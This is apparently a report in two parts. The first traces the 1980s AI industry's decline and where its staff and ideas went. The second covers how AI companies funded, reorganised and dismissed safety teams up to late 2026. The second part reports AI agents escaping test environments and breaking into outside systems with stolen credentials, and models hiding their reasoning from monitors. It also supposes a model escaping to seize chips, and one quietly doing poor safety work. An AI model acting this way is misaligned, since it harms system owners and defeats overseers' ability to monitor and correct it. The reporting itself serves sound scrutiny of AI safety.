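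The *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* found that AI vendors' revenue more than doubled between 1988 and 1993. But the market was not profitable, vendors "came and went by the dozens", and only one had sales above $40 million in 1993. These findings cover more than expert systems, so they do not refute Harmon. They do suggest that the lasting problem was too little profit shared among too many firms, rather than a complete loss of interest in AI.

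### One book and a few memories

All these comparisons involve about a dozen firms, and most of the failed ones had several problems at once. LMI, for example, had little money, few sales, expensive hardware and a shareholder that competed with it. We can't test whether changing just one of these would have saved it.

The written sources also overlap. The Phillips thesis repeatedly cites Harvey Newquist's *The Brain Makers* (1994), a journalist's history of the industry. In the thesis's hardware chapter, 15 of the 54 notes cite Newquist and another 13 cite Knight. Graylin and colleagues interviewed both men and used Newquist's book and annual reports, so when the two MIT studies agree, they are often relying on the same people. Patrick Winston, who supervised the Phillips thesis, had also advised Gold Hill and started his own AI company.

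The defence history also has limits. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), and the contract ended before they had finished. *Computer technology*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, notes that they drew on archives as well as interviews, but concentrated on individual managers and did not cover the technology in much depth.

The founders at the 2018 meeting were recalling events from about thirty years earlier, often at companies that had made or lost them money. Harmon, for one, had been far more hopeful in 1990. Weinreb, who worked at Symbolics, praised both MIT studies, which is some reason to trust them on that company but much less reason to trust them on the software firms. Neither study cites Symbolics's order books, which could show whether research laboratories, defence contractors or corporations stopped buying first.

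## Where the staff and the research went

Between late 1986 and 1991, Symbolics, Teknowledge, IntelliCorp and Envos cut more than 600 jobs between them, and LMI went out of business. Some of the people who left rebuilt ideas from their old work elsewhere. They could rarely take the programs themselves, which belonged to their former employers or ran only on Lisp machines.

### Teams that left together

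At Symbolics, Dan Weinreb created Statice, an object-oriented database. An ordinary database stores information in tables, which is awkward for some programs, such as one that designs bicycles. In memory, the program has an object for each wheel, linked to other objects for the rim, the hub and 32 spokes. To save the wheel in tables, a programmer has to write code to split it into rows and to restore the links when someone reopens the design. An object-oriented database saves the objects with their links intact.

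Weinreb left Symbolics in 1988 with several co-workers and founded Object Design, which made a database like Statice for C++. Symbolics could sell Statice only to people with Lisp machines, whereas C++ was becoming a mainstream language. Weinreb calls Object Design very successful. He is not a neutral source, but the company's database, ObjectStore, has lasted, and the release notes for IgniteTech's *ObjectStore Standard 2025.2* (2025) list new features.

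LMI's process-control group had a similar history. Michael Levin, who had helped write an early Lisp compiler at MIT, joined LMI in 1984 and designed the part of PICON that applied rules to facts. According to McJones's *Remembering Michael Levin (1940-2025)*, Levin and several colleagues could see by 1986 that LMI was failing, so they left and co-founded Gensym. Their product, G2, resembled PICON, but they wrote it from scratch.

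Gensym went public in 1996, which later paid for Levin's retirement. By 1999 it had more than 250 employees and annual revenue of $35 million, according to Phillips, but its shares had lost about three-quarters of their value. Gensym (2007) reported revenue of $4.1 million from products and services in the first three months of that year, less than half the 1999 rate. It made a small profit that quarter but owed $264,000 more than it owned.

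The software company Versata bought Gensym that August, according to the company database Inknowvation. Gensym came under Ignite Technologies in 2015, in what IgniteTech (2015) called a "formal affiliation". IgniteTech released another version of G2 in December 2025 (IgniteTech, 2025), so the product has outlived LMI by almost four decades.

Coherent Thought also had a plausible plan, but it lasted only about three years. Barry Plotkin founded it after Teknowledge fired him in late 1987, and Denny Brown joined him. Brown told the Computer History Museum that they took the design of Lisp programming tools and rebuilt it in C for mainframes. They were working towards a version for CICS, the IBM software that many companies used to process transactions. Large companies were paying high prices for mainframe shells, so there was demand for this kind of product.

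Teknowledge sued shortly after Coherent Thought started. Brown says the lawsuit lowered the company's valuation in its first round of funding, so the founders must have given up a larger share for the same money. The company was looking for a second round in 1990 when Iraq invaded Kuwait. Investors became cautious, and Coherent Thought's backers stopped funding it.

Advanced Decision Systems deliberately started a new company. In 1981 the US government wanted a tool for finding relevant documents in large collections. Brian McCune suggested building one around EMYCIN, the Stanford shell made from MYCIN, and the firm called the result RUBRIC. It used rules like MYCIN's. For example, an analyst could treat the words "embassy" and "explosion" in one news story as strong evidence that the story was about terrorism, and either word alone as weak evidence.

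In 1986 a small team at the firm began looking through about 25 prototypes for one to sell as a packaged product. They could not make their first choice run fast enough, so they turned to their second, RUBRIC, and rewrote it in C. In 1988 the firm spun it off as a new company, Verity, with venture capital. Customers needed help to use the software until Verity released a PC version in 1993. Verity went public in 1995 as an internet company, though McCune thought it was barely a PC software company by then.

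Verity's success made it harder for its parent, Advanced Decision Systems, to keep a research group together. McCune recalled that everyone the parent firm hired afterwards wanted to create the next Verity. The firm started three companies, but only Verity did very well. In 1991 the consulting firm Booz Allen & Hamilton bought Advanced Decision Systems for about $10 million, roughly half what McCune thought it would have sold for two years earlier.

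Most of these people left well before their employers failed. Levin's group left LMI the year before it went bankrupt, and Weinreb left Symbolics almost five years before it did. The companies lost some of their most capable staff while they still needed new products. LMI in particular had been counting on PICON.

### Individual moves

Sanjiv Sidhu took perhaps the most profitable route. According to D Magazine, he was working on a doctorate in systems engineering when he took a job at Texas Instruments' AI laboratory in Dallas. The company was using computer simulations to make its factories more efficient. Patent Leaderboard's *Sanjiv S. Siduh* [sic] lists him and two others as inventors on a December 1989 TI patent for a "real-time scheduling system".

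By then Sidhu had left. In 1988 he and Ken Sharma founded the company that became i2 Technologies to sell planning software to manufacturers. In a steel mill, for example, moving an urgent order to the front of the queue delays other orders, which may leave a machine further down the line idle and a customer without steel. Sidhu said that earlier computers had lacked the power to represent a whole production process and calculate the effects of one change. In 1995, i2 added two steel-scheduling systems from Carnegie Group to its products.

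By 1998, i2 had revenue of $362 million, more than three times Symbolics's highest annual revenue. IT History Society's *i2 Technologies* says that i2's revenue passed $1 billion in 2000 and that JDA Software bought the company in January 2010. Sidhu had never managed anyone before founding i2, which is another reason to doubt that inexperienced management caused the earlier failures. But he left TI while it was still selling Lisp machines, so his career shows what someone trained in a corporate AI group could do and is little evidence of what happened to people who lost their jobs.

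Trilogy, which sold software for sales departments, got its ideas partly through university teaching. Joe Liemandt founded it in 1990 with other Stanford students, after learning about AI from Edward Feigenbaum and others there. They built a general version of XCON that salespeople could use to assemble a valid order. Unlike the sellers of shells, Trilogy supplied much of the knowledge itself, and it wrote its products in C++ from the start. In 1991 it hired David Franke from MCC, a research consortium in Austin. Phillips says Franke gave the young firm more credibility, and it soon made its first major sale, a $3.5 million contract with Hewlett-Packard.

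Others moved in many directions:

- Patrick Dussud, whom Weinreb calls the major Lisp expert at TI, went on to Microsoft.
- Tom Knight of Symbolics was at the MIT AI Laboratory in 1999.
- Jan Aikins, who had worked at the shell company Aion, finished her career at NASA's Ames research centre, as Peter Friedland told the Computer History Museum.
- Rodney Brooks, a founder of Lucid, later co-founded the robot maker iRobot.
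- Phil Cooper of Palladian became an investor, first with Harvard's venture capital group and then at Goldman Sachs.

Weinreb eventually returned to Lisp, though not to AI. He joined ITA Software, which was writing an airline reservation system whose core was in Common Lisp. He thought ITA almost certainly had the largest team of Common Lisp programmers in the world, but he still wished he had a Lisp machine.

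### Ideas in ordinary software

Garbage collection is one of the best-documented links between Lisp and ordinary software. *How It All Started…AKA the Birth of the CLR* (Dussud, 2006) describes the origins of Microsoft's Common Language Runtime, which runs programs written in C# and several other languages. Dussud and his colleagues had joined another Microsoft group to build the runtime, but the two groups disagreed about how to manage memory.

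The other side favoured explicit memory management, in which each part of a program adds one to an object's counter when it starts using the object and subtracts one when it finishes. The object is deleted when the count reaches zero. If a programmer forgets a subtraction, the object takes up memory for as long as the program runs. An extra subtraction can delete an object that another part of the program still needs. Garbage collection avoids both mistakes.

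The group split in two, and Dussud's half chose to work on garbage collection. Dussud, a former Lisp machine developer, wrote a prototype of the collector in Common Lisp, then wrote a program to translate it into C++. The translated code went into one of Microsoft's main products.

The evidence for Java is weaker. Weinreb has "no question" that Lisp was a huge influence on Java, and through Java on C#, but he offers no comparable history. Java uses garbage collection, but Lisp had it long before anyone built a Lisp machine, so Java's designers could have learned about it without the companies of the 1980s. In *A brief interview with Common Lisp creator Dr. Scott Fahlman* (Alhajaji, 2022), Fahlman, one of the language's main designers, said that the rest of the industry took a long time to accept garbage collection.

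The link between object databases for Lisp and those for C++ is the people who built them. Weinreb and his colleagues had already built Statice, an object database for Lisp, when they started on one for C++, so they knew which problems to expect. They could not simply have translated Statice, because C++ programs represent objects very differently and have no built-in garbage collector.

NASA's CLIPS was a low-cost imitation of ART, Inference's expert-system shell. The name stands for "C Language Integrated Production System", where a "production" is a rule. Other companies could use ART's way of writing rules without buying ART or a Lisp machine, so the method spread without anyone changing jobs.

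Business-rule software descends from expert systems, and some of the same companies sold both. Phillips found that by 1999 Neuron Data, which had once sold expert-system shells, was selling customer-service software based on business rules. Platinum Technology was selling Aion, a former expert-system shell, as a tool for developing business rules. Platinum had bought Trinzic, which was formed when the company Aion merged with AICorp.

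Not all business-rule software came from expert systems. A bank's programmers could write "refuse any loan above $50,000 without a manager's approval" in COBOL, an older business language, without having heard of MYCIN. Expert-system shells kept such rules separate from the rest of the program, so that staff could read and change them more easily. A product that does the same resembles a shell, but that alone doesn't prove where its designers got the idea.

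Work on a Lisp program may even have helped the Lisp machine's main competitor, the Unix workstation. Fritz Kunze of Franz, a Lisp company, told the Computer History Museum that Richard Fateman, a professor at Berkeley, wanted to run Macsyma on DEC's new VAX computers. Macsyma was an algebra program written in Lisp that needed a lot of memory, but no available operating system could make proper use of the VAX's large address space. Kunze says Fateman paid Bill Joy to build a version of Unix with paging, which keeps parts of a large program on disk until the computer needs them. Joy later co-founded Sun, whose Unix workstations took many of Symbolics's customers. Kunze is unreliable on dates, and Joy probably had other reasons to improve Unix, but the story is plausible.

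### Genera and other software with few ways out

Genera, Symbolics's operating system and programming tools, was much harder to move than any of these ideas. The emulator for DEC's Alpha chip let it run on hardware that Symbolics didn't make. By 1999 a successor company, Symbolics Technology, owned the assets and was still supporting and upgrading Genera. Compaq and Hewlett-Packard then dropped the Alpha, so Genera again depended on a discontinued computer.

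The software survived in good order. Symbolics' *Open Genera Installation Guide* (2018) describes a version that came with Statice, Concordia (a document system), Joshua (an expert-system language), and support for Fortran, Pascal and C. It also included a source-control system once reserved for Symbolics' own staff and an index of which functions called which others. A programmer has since ported the emulator to Intel and ARM processors, but still needed permission from the owner of Symbolics' rights.

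Symbolics's version of Macsyma, which was in the same package, would not run without a separate licence key. Over thirty years earlier, in the early 1980s, Kunze had wanted to sell Macsyma and assumed that anyone could because taxpayers had funded its development. He then found that Symbolics had a licence and claimed to own the code. "So, that code was kind of locked up," he said, and he sold Lisp instead.

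Kunze also ran into a problem with code that people had taken from job to job without settling who owned it. Around 1985 the research institute SRI wanted Franz to sell some of SRI's Lisp software, and arranged for SRI's venture fund to invest $1.5 million in Franz. Kunze discovered that SRI did not clearly own the programs, because employees had brought them from earlier jobs, so Franz could not safely sell them. Franz kept the money, earned about $150,000 a year in interest on it, and eventually bought back the investment for 25 cents on the dollar.

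Some products found a buyer. Palladian had charged $136,000 a copy for its Operations Advisor, a planning tool for manufacturers, but struggled to sell it. In 1987 it sold the entire product to Carnegie Group for $30,000, less than a quarter of the price of one copy. By 1990 Carnegie Group offered a PC version for $4,000. A product could therefore be worth keeping even if the company that made it wasn't, as long as someone could move it to a cheaper computer.

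Xerox's Lisp environment is now more openly available than Genera. Envos sold it as Medley before closing in 1989. The Medley Interlisp Project now publishes Medley's code in a public repository, along with a C program that emulates the computer it needs. The project has also revived NoteCards, Envos's program for linking notes.

Anyone who can program may therefore repair or extend Medley. In its *2025 Medley Interlisp Annual Report*, the Medley Interlisp Project thanks volunteers for tutorial videos, a beginner's guide and a game, and says its main long-term goal is to be able to continue without its original developers. That suggests it still depends heavily on them. Public code removes the legal obstacle, but somebody still has to understand a large system that very few people learned to use. LMI's designs have the same shortage of expertise and a legal obstacle as well, because nobody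 knows who owns them.

### Cyc after MCC

Doug Lenat's Cyc, an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge, survived by changing funders. It began in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan's Fifth Generation Project. A new law protected the companies from antitrust suits over joint research.

Lenat told the Computer History Museum that about 20 companies each paid MCC $2 million to $3 million a year, or $40 million to $50 million in total. Cyc was one of several projects that shared the money. The companies hoped to profit from research that might take ten years to pay off, partly from a share of the revenue of any firms that MCC created.

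Phillips says the Pentagon also funded MCC. Lenat calls government funding a "common misconception" that arose partly because MCC's chief executive, Admiral Bobby Inman, had worked at the National Security Agency and the CIA. Lenat worked at MCC for ten years and is probably right about the consortium's basic funding, though individual projects may have had government contracts.

By 1993 several of Cyc's funders were complaining about overhead of 300 per cent. If MCC calculated this in the usual way, every dollar spent directly on research came with three dollars in shared costs such as buildings and administration, so a $1 million contribution would have paid for only $250,000 of work on Cyc. Cyc was also far from finished after almost ten years, which gave its funders another good reason to stop paying.

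After a long battle, MCC ended the Cyc project at the end of 1994. Lenat founded Cycorp in 1995 and licensed the technology from MCC. Apple gave Cycorp money that year, and funding also came from the drug company Glaxo, the NSA and other government agencies. Each funder could pay for the use of Cyc that interested it, whereas MCC's members had to agree on a common research programme.

Cyc had advantages that Genera lacked. MCC was willing to license it, and Lenat, who knew it best, was willing to keep working on it. Cyc was also easier to move to a new computer because it was a large collection of facts, while Genera was an operating system built for one processor. But Ramanathan Guha, Lenat's main partner on Cyc, left and was working at Netscape, the web browser company, by 1999.

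The change also didn't solve Cyc's research or commercial problems. Lenat had gone to MCC to fix three or four weaknesses he thought would stop expert systems from growing, such as each new rule taking longer to add than the one before. He later said his team had solved them and found "approximately 136 other big problems" he had not thought of. In 1999, by Phillips's account, Cycorp was still struggling to find a market, and one source said Lenat's control of the company made it hard to recruit a chief executive or salespeople. But Cycorp kept going, and in 2018 Lenat described it as a large customer of Franz's Common Lisp.

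### How many people stayed in AI?

We can't infer from these careers what proportion of the staff stayed in AI. Phillips traced thirteen firms up to 1999, but not their employees. Most of the firms still existed in some form, though that is weak evidence of what happened to their staff. Gold Hill counts as a survivor even though it had lost most of its employees by 1990.

The Computer History Museum's meetings brought together about twenty people from the industry, nearly all of them founders, managers or senior researchers. Burt Grad, the organiser, could not get anyone from Aion or AICorp to attend. One of Aion's founders had died, and Grad said the others he asked wished him well but "wouldn't come up here".

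People who did well are much easier to find. Levin's company went public, Dussud helped build a product with millions of users, and Weinreb wrote a widely read blog. A technician who lost a job at Symbolics's factory in 1988 and went to work for an aerospace company probably left no public trace.

Histories can make former staff look more successful than they were, because notable careers are more likely to be mentioned. Suppose 500 people lose their jobs. Fifty go on to notable careers in technology, and histories mention half of them. The other 450 have ordinary careers or leave the industry, and histories mention only 2 per cent of them. A reader will find 25 notable careers and 9 others, so almost three-quarters of the known cases will be successes, although only a tenth of the whole group succeeded.

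It is also unclear who should count as having stayed in AI. Levin did stay, since Gensym's G2 was an expert system, but the company described its business as "intelligent operations management". Weinreb used Lisp at ITA for a transaction system. Sidhu's scheduling software came out of an AI laboratory, but customers bought it to run their factories. In the early 1990s, investors avoided companies that mentioned AI, so a person could do much the same work under a different job title.

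Patrick Winston, who directed the MIT AI Laboratory, founded Ascent Technology with three others in 1986. Its main business became scheduling gates and staff for airlines and airports. Ascent took no venture capital. Phillips suggests that Winston's connection with the laboratory may have put off venture capitalists, who were still afraid of AI. During the Gulf War crisis of 1990 and 1991, Ascent spent ten weeks writing DART, a system to help the US military move troops and supplies. Later, about one-third of its revenue came from DARPA and two-thirds from commercial customers. A count of AI companies based on their advertising might have missed Ascent.

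A better count would begin with a complete staff list, such as one of the roughly 940 people Symbolics employed at the end of 1986, and try to trace everyone on it. It would need to separate researchers and programmers from factory and sales staff, most of whom had never worked in AI. Patents, conference papers and company filings would help to find the researchers. Someone would have had to ask many of the others where they went.

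## How AI companies fund, redirect and cut safety teams

Like the corporate AI groups of the 1980s, a safety team depends on an employer that has other uses for its money. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all employ such teams, and between late 2025 and late 2026 each of them reorganised a team or changed its work. News stories often treat all such changes as cuts, but four different things can happen:

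- **The company dissolves a team.** Its members usually move to other teams, and some of their work may continue there.
- **The company withholds resources.** The team still exists but cannot run the experiments it planned.
- **The work changes direction.** The same people study different questions.
- **The company dismisses members.** The team continues without them, and the others may become more cautious.

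### What a safety team needs

Anyone can question a released model and record its answers. But some research requires reading the numbers a model computes internally while working on an answer, and companies rarely let outsiders do this with their best models. Researchers also need early access to find problems before a model's release.

Safety teams also need a lot of computing power. Suppose eight researchers want to find out whether a new training method teaches models to hide their mistakes. They need 500 chips for two weeks, at $2 per chip per hour, which comes to $336,000. If each researcher costs the company $500,000 a year, all eight cost about $154,000 over the same two weeks. The company could keep paying them and still stop the experiment by giving the chips to another team.

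Different people usually control each of these resources:

| What the team needs | Who can usually withdraw it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries and company shares | Senior executives | Staff leave |
| Computing power | Managers who divide up the chips | Experiments shrink or wait |
| Unreleased models | Research and security managers | The team studies older models |
| Permission to publish | Research, legal and communications managers | Outsiders cannot check or use the results |
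| Permission to work with outside experts | Safety and legal managers | The company mostly checks itself |

In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

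Some safety teams also help make the product. Anthropic's web page *Alignment* describes a team that studies the risks of AI models and also develops training methods, data and an "ideal persona" for Claude, the company's AI assistant. Anthropic would find it hard to dissolve a team that helps train its main product. But the team's managers have a reason to move people from work on long-term risks to the next version of Claude whenever a release is close.

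### Superalignment and the 20 per cent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to find ways of controlling AI much more capable than people. OpenAI promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had already secured, to be used over that period.

This promise was smaller than it sounded, because it did not cover computing power that OpenAI bought later. If the company had 100 units of capacity in July 2023, reserved 20 for the team and then doubled its capacity every year, it would have 800 units three years later, and the team's 20 would be 2.5 per cent of the total. OpenAI also did not say how much the team would get each year, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the company was falling behind on its promise.

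When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That month Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing the 20 per cent it had pledged. OpenAI still had three years to meet the pledge, but it dissolved the team that month and moved the remaining members to other research groups.

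The team had already lost people in other ways. The Decoder, summarising a Vox report, counted at least seven AGI safety staff who had left OpenAI since November 2023. Sutskever, Leike, Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and William Saunders had resigned. OpenAI had dismissed the other two, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks.

Leike also publicly complained that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). This complaint is broader than one about a shortage of chips, and harder to check. The shortage is better evidence about resources because the requests and refusals would have left records inside OpenAI, though the company has not published them.

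Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals, some with target dates, and according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it archives each goal after completing or meaningfully changing it. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method for getting past its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to find at least as many weaknesses as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people to report them. The target date was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic announced that it had finished on October 6, 2026.

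Outsiders can check a dated goal more easily than a share of computing power whose total is secret. But Anthropic chose this goal, ran the comparison and judged its own success. It could also have changed the goal, although the change would have appeared on its website. Because the goal specifies a result, it doesn't guarantee the team any particular number of people or chips.

### Teams that OpenAI broke up

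Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised the company on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for AGI. When he resigned in October 2024, OpenAI moved the team's members to other groups instead of keeping the team going under a new leader. Brundage said he wanted to be more independent and to publish more freely. He also thought that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI.

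The previous month OpenAI had set up a Mission Alignment team under Josh Achiam, which was mainly meant to help employees and the public understand the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved the team, moved its six or seven other members elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist". OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation. The company probably lost little technical safety research, because the team did little of it.

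The most important and most disputed of these changes involved OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent one. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of that month.

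Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the Financial Times report for The Next Web, a technology news site, without first asking OpenAI for comment. The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson told the site, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

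The two sides agree on much of what happened. Senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for separate kinds of risk, and apparently nobody lost a job. According to Constantin, OpenAI called this streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Constantin's main criticism was that no single team could now see all the risks together.

That could matter when two risks combine. Suppose the cybersecurity specialists find that a new model sometimes escapes from test environments, while another team finds that the model can train a better version of itself given enough chips. Each team might consider its own result manageable, but together they mean that the model might escape, take over someone else's chips and use them to improve itself. Jain could notice this because both teams report to her, but she would need time and staff to look for such combinations. Having someone do that job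 matters more than whether OpenAI still calls the arrangement a team.

### New priorities at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly pursued the long-term goal of understanding models completely, by splitting them into meaningful parts and working out how the parts interact. On December 3, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that over the previous year the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

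One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to find out what it is doing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies search this text for signs of bad behaviour. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their thinking without writing it down, companies will need to inspect the models' internal activity instead.

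The team also had real incidents to investigate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, after a contractor's test environment mistakenly gave them internet access. In a fourth case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Investigators may be able to use interpretability research to find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

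Research results also mattered. Researchers had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but they were making progress with methods that translate its internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already ran monitors based on such methods, although Lindsey did not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

This was a change of direction rather than a cut, because none of these reasons concerns the budget and the team kept some basic research on how models think and how training affects their behaviour in new situations. Anthropic's managers probably had commercial reasons to welcome the change, since customers are unlikely to trust a model that breaks into other people's systems. But it also made sense for safety, and it is hard to tell how much each motive mattered.

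Google DeepMind's experience suggests that the research results could have been enough to prompt this shift. In December 2025, months before these incidents, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues there published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Over the previous year, their team had also turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models, towards problems that directly affected whether AGI would go well and that it was unusually well placed to solve. Earlier in 2025, the team had reported disappointing results on practical tasks from a popular method for splitting models into parts.

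But when both companies make the same change, fewer people work on the older goal. The difference may matter if a model has a dangerous habit that nobody has thought of. For example, a monitor trained to detect lying might miss a model that quietly does poor work on safety research. A complete account of the model could in principle reveal that habit, but might come too late to help with models already in use. University researchers could continue the work, though they have less computing power and usually cannot study the internals of the newest models.

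### Dismissals before October 2026

Outsiders had little information with which to judge OpenAI's dismissal of Aschenbrenner and Izmailov in 2024. Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* relied on one person with knowledge of the matter, and it was unclear what information the two men had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on safety at the time, but Izmailov worked on reasoning and had only spent time on the safety team, so not everyone would count both dismissals as cuts to that team.

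In February 2026 the US radio station KFGO, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had fired a top safety executive after she opposed plans to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said it had fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Her firing may have been unrelated to safety. The same week, a researcher openly resigned over OpenAI's plan for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared could be used to manipulate people.

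### The three researchers fired in October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni lost their jobs at OpenAI around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an independent non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Wang, a programme manager, had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

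OpenAI first said publicly that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On October 9 it described a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. The company also claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). It did not give details or connect the firings with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

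The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on X. Their cases differ:

| Researcher | Reason, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing |
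| Wang | Access to an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove it when she asked |
| Balesni | Putting safety before OpenAI's near-term corporate interests, in his view | He removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed |

Korbak said OpenAI gave him the reason only verbally, before a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Wang admits that she opened a sensitive email meant for the executive. She says she clicked on it by accident because the two inboxes were combined, and that she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, and says he did so in discussion with board members and senior executives.

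All three denied leaking information for The Information's September 1 article about Astra. The article concerned a supposed new design that would make models harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. They also mentioned a rumour about a shared memo from the board, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

OpenAI and Korbak may be describing the same conduct. OpenAI could regard some of what he told METR, or how he sent it, as mishandling sensitive information, while he regarded it as a normal part of the investigation. That would fit his statement that OpenAI objected to how he communicated, not to his talking to METR at all. But it would not explain the other two cases, and OpenAI has not published the policies it says they broke.

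The researchers' account is more detailed, but they have an interest in defending themselves, and OpenAI may have legal reasons not to publish evidence about former employees. An outsider could not decide who is right without seeing the policies in force at the time, the messages to METR and the results of OpenAI's investigation.

The letter's complaint about fear could be valid even if OpenAI had good reasons for all three dismissals. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for sudden dismissal, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. A researcher who wants to ask METR whether a strange test result is dangerous may decide not to if the rules are unclear and a mistake could end their career.

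The researchers asked OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outside organisations, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said on September 12 that independent evaluators would get ongoing access similar to an employee's. The researchers feared that OpenAI might use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR or limit its access. If evaluators get the promised access, that will be evidence against this concern, but not against the complaint that employees are afraid.

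### Hiring and headcounts

Departures attract more attention than hiring, so news stories alone make safety staffing look worse than it is. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to 16 that year. The same month, Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind wrote that their AGI safety and alignment team had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent so far in 2024. Together, those increases made the team about 90 per cent larger than at the start of 2023.

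Some safety staff also moved between companies. Fortune reported that Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, went to Anthropic in 2024. Korbak had worked at Anthropic earlier, and Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before she returned to OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI was therefore recruiting safety staff again within a year or so of losing about half of them.

The evidence from Meta is weaker. The Information reported in November 2023 that the company had broken up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the group making generative AI products. That team worked on problems such as unfair treatment of different groups of users, so it is not directly comparable with Superalignment. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division while continuing to recruit for a new research group there. Most of those jobs were unrelated to safety, but the cuts show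 that a company can dismiss AI staff while spending heavily on AI.

Reliable totals are scarce because companies count safety staff differently. A count of Anthropic's alignment team could include everyone who trains Claude to behave well or only those who study severe risks. OpenAI's Preparedness specialists may disappear from a list of safety teams when they join other groups, even if they do the same work. A headcount would also have missed the Superalignment team's reported shortage of chips.

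### Revenue and losses

The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. The Wall Street Journal reported that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. OpenAI says it is still growing rapidly.

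Dismissing safety staff would do little to reduce a loss of that size. If OpenAI had 200 of them, each costing $1 million a year, dismissing them all would save $50 million a quarter, less than half of 1 per cent of the loss. A company in that position could save more by buying fewer chips, so a safety team could lose computing power long before its salaries were at risk.

By late October 2026, Anthropic had filed the documents US regulators require before it could sell shares to the public (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticises AI companies, thinks Anthropic's safety culture is relatively strong but still inadequate. Public shareholders may press the company harder to explain research that doesn't increase its revenue.

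Google and Meta can fund safety research with advertising revenue, but that money is limited. The Next Web reported in October that data centre spending had pushed Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more cash on operations and investment than they were bringing in.

OpenAI broke up safety teams, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind changed their research priorities, while the AI industry was growing and each company had more money and chips to divide every year. These decisions are poor evidence of what the companies would do if revenue fell and investors stopped covering their losses.

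## What the 1980s record suggests for safety teams

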